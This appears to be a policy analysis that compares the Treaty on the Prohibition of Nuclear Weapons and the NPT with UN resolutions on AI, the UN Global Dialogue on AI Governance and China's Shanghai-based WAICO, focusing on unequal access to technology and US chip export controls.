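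The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, applies the same prohibitions to every member. Under Article 1, no party may develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Parties also may not let another state station nuclear weapons on their territory, and they may not help anyone do what the treaty forbids. The rule against helping matters most to American allies, because a NATO member could join only if it stopped taking part in the alliance's nuclear planning.

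A nuclear-armed state can join the ban treaty in two ways. It can eliminate its weapons first and let inspectors verify this afterwards, or it can join while still armed, in which case it must take the weapons out of operation immediately and destroy them under a binding plan. In 2022 the parties set a ten-year deadline for this destruction, whereas Article VI of the NPT sets no deadline for disarmament. But they also decided that they did not yet need to choose the international authority that would verify the destruction.

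The ban treaty is harder to leave than the NPT. A member must give 12 months' notice instead of three, and if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends.

### Does the ban undermine the NPT?

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states declared in 2018 that the ban treaty contradicts the NPT and risks undermining it. Some worry that a state could leave the NPT and cite its membership of the ban treaty as proof of good intentions. Critics also complain that the ban treaty uses an old inspection standard. It does not require an Additional Protocol, which many countries have accepted and which gives IAEA inspectors more power to look for undeclared activities. Article 18 adds to concerns that the ban treaty undermines the NPT, because it protects members' duties under other agreements only where these are "consistent with the Treaty".

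The complaint about inspections is weak because the NPT does not require an Additional Protocol either, and Article 3 of the ban treaty obliges members to keep at least the safeguards they had when the ban treaty came into force. A member without full safeguards must start negotiating them within 180 days. The worry about departures is stronger, since Pretorius and Sauer suggested that states leaving the NPT could transfer their safeguards to the ban treaty. But no state has done so, and the ban treaty's members called the NPT the "cornerstone" of disarmament and non-proliferation in their 2022 declaration.

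Supporters reply that the ban carries out Article VI, and the 2022 declaration calls a comprehensive prohibition "a necessary and effective measure" towards disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states can fairly answer that negotiations cannot disarm anyone if no nuclear-armed state takes part. But they chose to stay away, so this answer does little to show that they are meeting their obligation under Article VI.

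### More members and more usable warheads

The nuclear ban treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026 (allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, 2026). Together they make up just over half of the world's states, a threshold the treaty crossed in September 2025 (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold*, 2025). Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, three of the five countries that have needed US chip licences since November 2026, are parties. Brazil has signed but not ratified the treaty.

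Most members of the ban treaty gave up little by joining. The *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026*, published by Norwegian People's Aid, which supports the ban, counts 74 parties at the end of 2025. Of these, 60 also belonged to regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons, so they had already renounced them. The states whose policies the treaty would change most have rejected it. In 2025, all nine nuclear-armed states voted against the annual UN resolution supporting the ban, as did 31 of the 33 states protected by an ally's nuclear weapons.

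The ban's supporters want arsenals to shrink, but Norwegian People's Aid estimates that the number of warheads available for military use rose 5 per cent, from 9,272 in 2017 to 9,745 in early 2026. The total including retired warheads fell slightly in 2025, to 12,187, but only because Russia and the United States dismantled retired weapons. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all expanded their arsenals that year, and in March 2026 France announced its first increase in decades. The war in Ukraine and rivalry between the great powers explain this growth much better than the ban does, but there is no sign that the ban has restrained any of these states.

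The ban's supporters have had a little more influence on how governments argue. The 2026 NPT review conference failed to adopt its final draft, but according to the news agency IPS, that draft referred to the humanitarian and environmental effects of nuclear testing for the first time. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* notes that the draft also still mentioned the ban treaty. The non-nuclear states lost ground on the inequality itself, however. Negotiators had weakened or removed the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not mean that states may keep their weapons indefinitely, a point that Malaysia and China had both raised in 1995.

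South Africa's ambassador, Xolisa Mabhongo, who presided over the ban treaty's review conference in New York, said it "defies credibility" that states could keep nuclear weapons forever and never use them. Vietnam's Do Hung Viet, who had chaired the NPT review in May, urged members to recruit more states and draw on survivors' testimony, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. The members also wanted progress on verifying disarmament and were working on a plan for the next five years. They were still meeting on 4 December, the final scheduled day, according to ICAN, the coalition that campaigns for the ban.

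### AI at the United Nations

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, drafted by the United States. It promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and calls on governments to help developing countries get fair access to it. In July the Assembly adopted a second resolution, drafted by China, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. It calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote.

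The United States and China could agree on the two resolutions because the texts commit them to so little. Neither mentions chips or export controls, and neither gives any country a right to buy anything. China can read the passage on non-discriminatory business as a criticism of American chip rules, but the United States could support it without changing those rules, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations. Both resolutions also leave out military AI, so they don't address the military risks that Washington uses to partly justify its chip controls. Article IV of the NPT has similar language about access "without discrimination", but the NPT is a binding treaty.

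A third resolution, in August 2025, created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, who do not represent governments, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. The United States, which had led the first resolution, voted against appointing the members in February 2026. In its preliminary report, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's capabilities. The panel supplies evidence and cannot tell governments what to do.

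Representatives of 170 countries took part in the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Donmez, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, 2026). The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests many governments care more about getting AI than about limiting it. However, the result combines rich and poor countries, and capacity-building can mean training officials as well as acquiring chips.

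The two priorities also overlap. Xinhua reported that Song Haitao, a panel member who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, argued that many developing countries can't assess and audit AI systems because AI infrastructure is so unevenly distributed. If he is right, a country without computing power has to rely on a foreign supplier's assurance that the models in its hospitals are safe. He recommended open-source AI so that these countries could adapt the technology to local needs. This also suits China, whose companies publish many of the leading open models.

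The Dialogue is open to every government, but it ends with a summary by its chairs rather than binding commitments. Its subject is civilian AI, but Secretary-General António Guterres warned, "The same models and chips have moved into the battlefield." An exporter can cite this overlap to refuse a sale even to a civilian buyer.

In Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026), Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, says that agreement among the UN's 193 members is "almost impossible". The UN may set up a fund to narrow the gap in access to AI, but Baerbock said in July that it was too early to discuss the fund's size. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

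### China's organization in Shanghai

China has meanwhile built an organization outside the UN, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founding members include China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, also lists Belarus, Serbia and Cuba, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian members.

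WAICO is an intergovernmental organization based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a Chinese state media report, summarises its aims as international cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Such general aims would not oblige China to sell chips to anyone. Nor would they oblige the United States, which is not a member, to loosen its export controls.

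President Xi Jinping addressed export controls more directly the next day, though without naming them. He opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), a Greek report. His most concrete offer was 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. If split equally, that would be about seven places a year for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries.

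Huawei showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system that links many of its chips to train large models, at the same conference. WAICO's members are obvious customers, but China does not yet make enough AI chips to meet its own demand. For now it can supply other countries with models much more easily than with large data centres.

WAICO's members have not necessarily chosen China over the United States. Kazakhstan was preparing to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, a month before it helped found WAICO. Indonesia and Brazil joined WAICO four months before the United States began requiring licences to export chips to them, so the licences cannot explain their decision.

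### Rejecting a technology or asking for a share

| | Nuclear ban treaty | UN resolutions on AI (2024) | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Nobody has nuclear weapons | Developing countries get more access to AI | Cooperation and wider benefits from AI |
| Support | 75 parties | Adopted without a vote | 29 founding members |
| Legal force | Binds its parties | None | An agreement among its members, with broad aims |
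| Position of the United States | Opposed | Led one and co-sponsored the other | Not a member |
| Position of China | Opposed | Led one and co-sponsored the other | Founder and host |

The ban treaty would make states equal by taking nuclear weapons away from all of them, so Nye's warning about a world in which any state may arm itself does not apply to it. The AI resolutions would do so by giving more countries the access to AI that a few already have. That could put dangerous capabilities in more hands, so the resolutions' supporters have to explain how they would manage the risk, for example by offering training and supervised access to models instead of unrestricted sales of chips.

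The two movements also have different bargaining power. Austria, Mexico and South Africa could bring the ban into force without the nuclear powers, but they have nothing to offer that would make those powers disarm. Countries that want AI need only one willing supplier to gain something. Because China can provide models and some chips, the United States has to consider what it might lose by refusing them. This may be one reason American officials promoted a statement on wider access to AI alongside Pax Silica, although the United States also has a commercial interest in selling the technology.

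Sceptics can argue that China is using the cause of equal access for its own ends. Xi's complaint about national security closely fits American export controls, and an organization in Shanghai helps Chinese companies win customers and influence technical standards. China also objects to unequal rules selectively. It votes against the nuclear ban, which would end its privilege under the NPT. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export several rare-earth minerals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, citing national security as a reason.

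Developing countries were asking for access to advanced technology long before China had any AI to offer. Brazil and India demanded civilian nuclear technology in the 1960s. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, developing countries tried to negotiate a UN code on technology transfer, but the talks failed, partly because rich countries would not accept binding rules. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Xi as calling WAICO an answer to "the call of the Global South", a description that flatters China but has a basis in these earlier demands.

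China's interests can explain why it founded WAICO, and the older demand can explain why Indonesia and Brazil joined. The members will learn more about China's intentions when helping them requires China to give something up. A Chinese company loses little by publishing a model it has already trained, but sending Huawei's scarce chips to Ethiopia would leave a Chinese customer without them. If China keeps the chips at home, WAICO's members will have another supplier of models but will still depend mainly on American technology to train their own.
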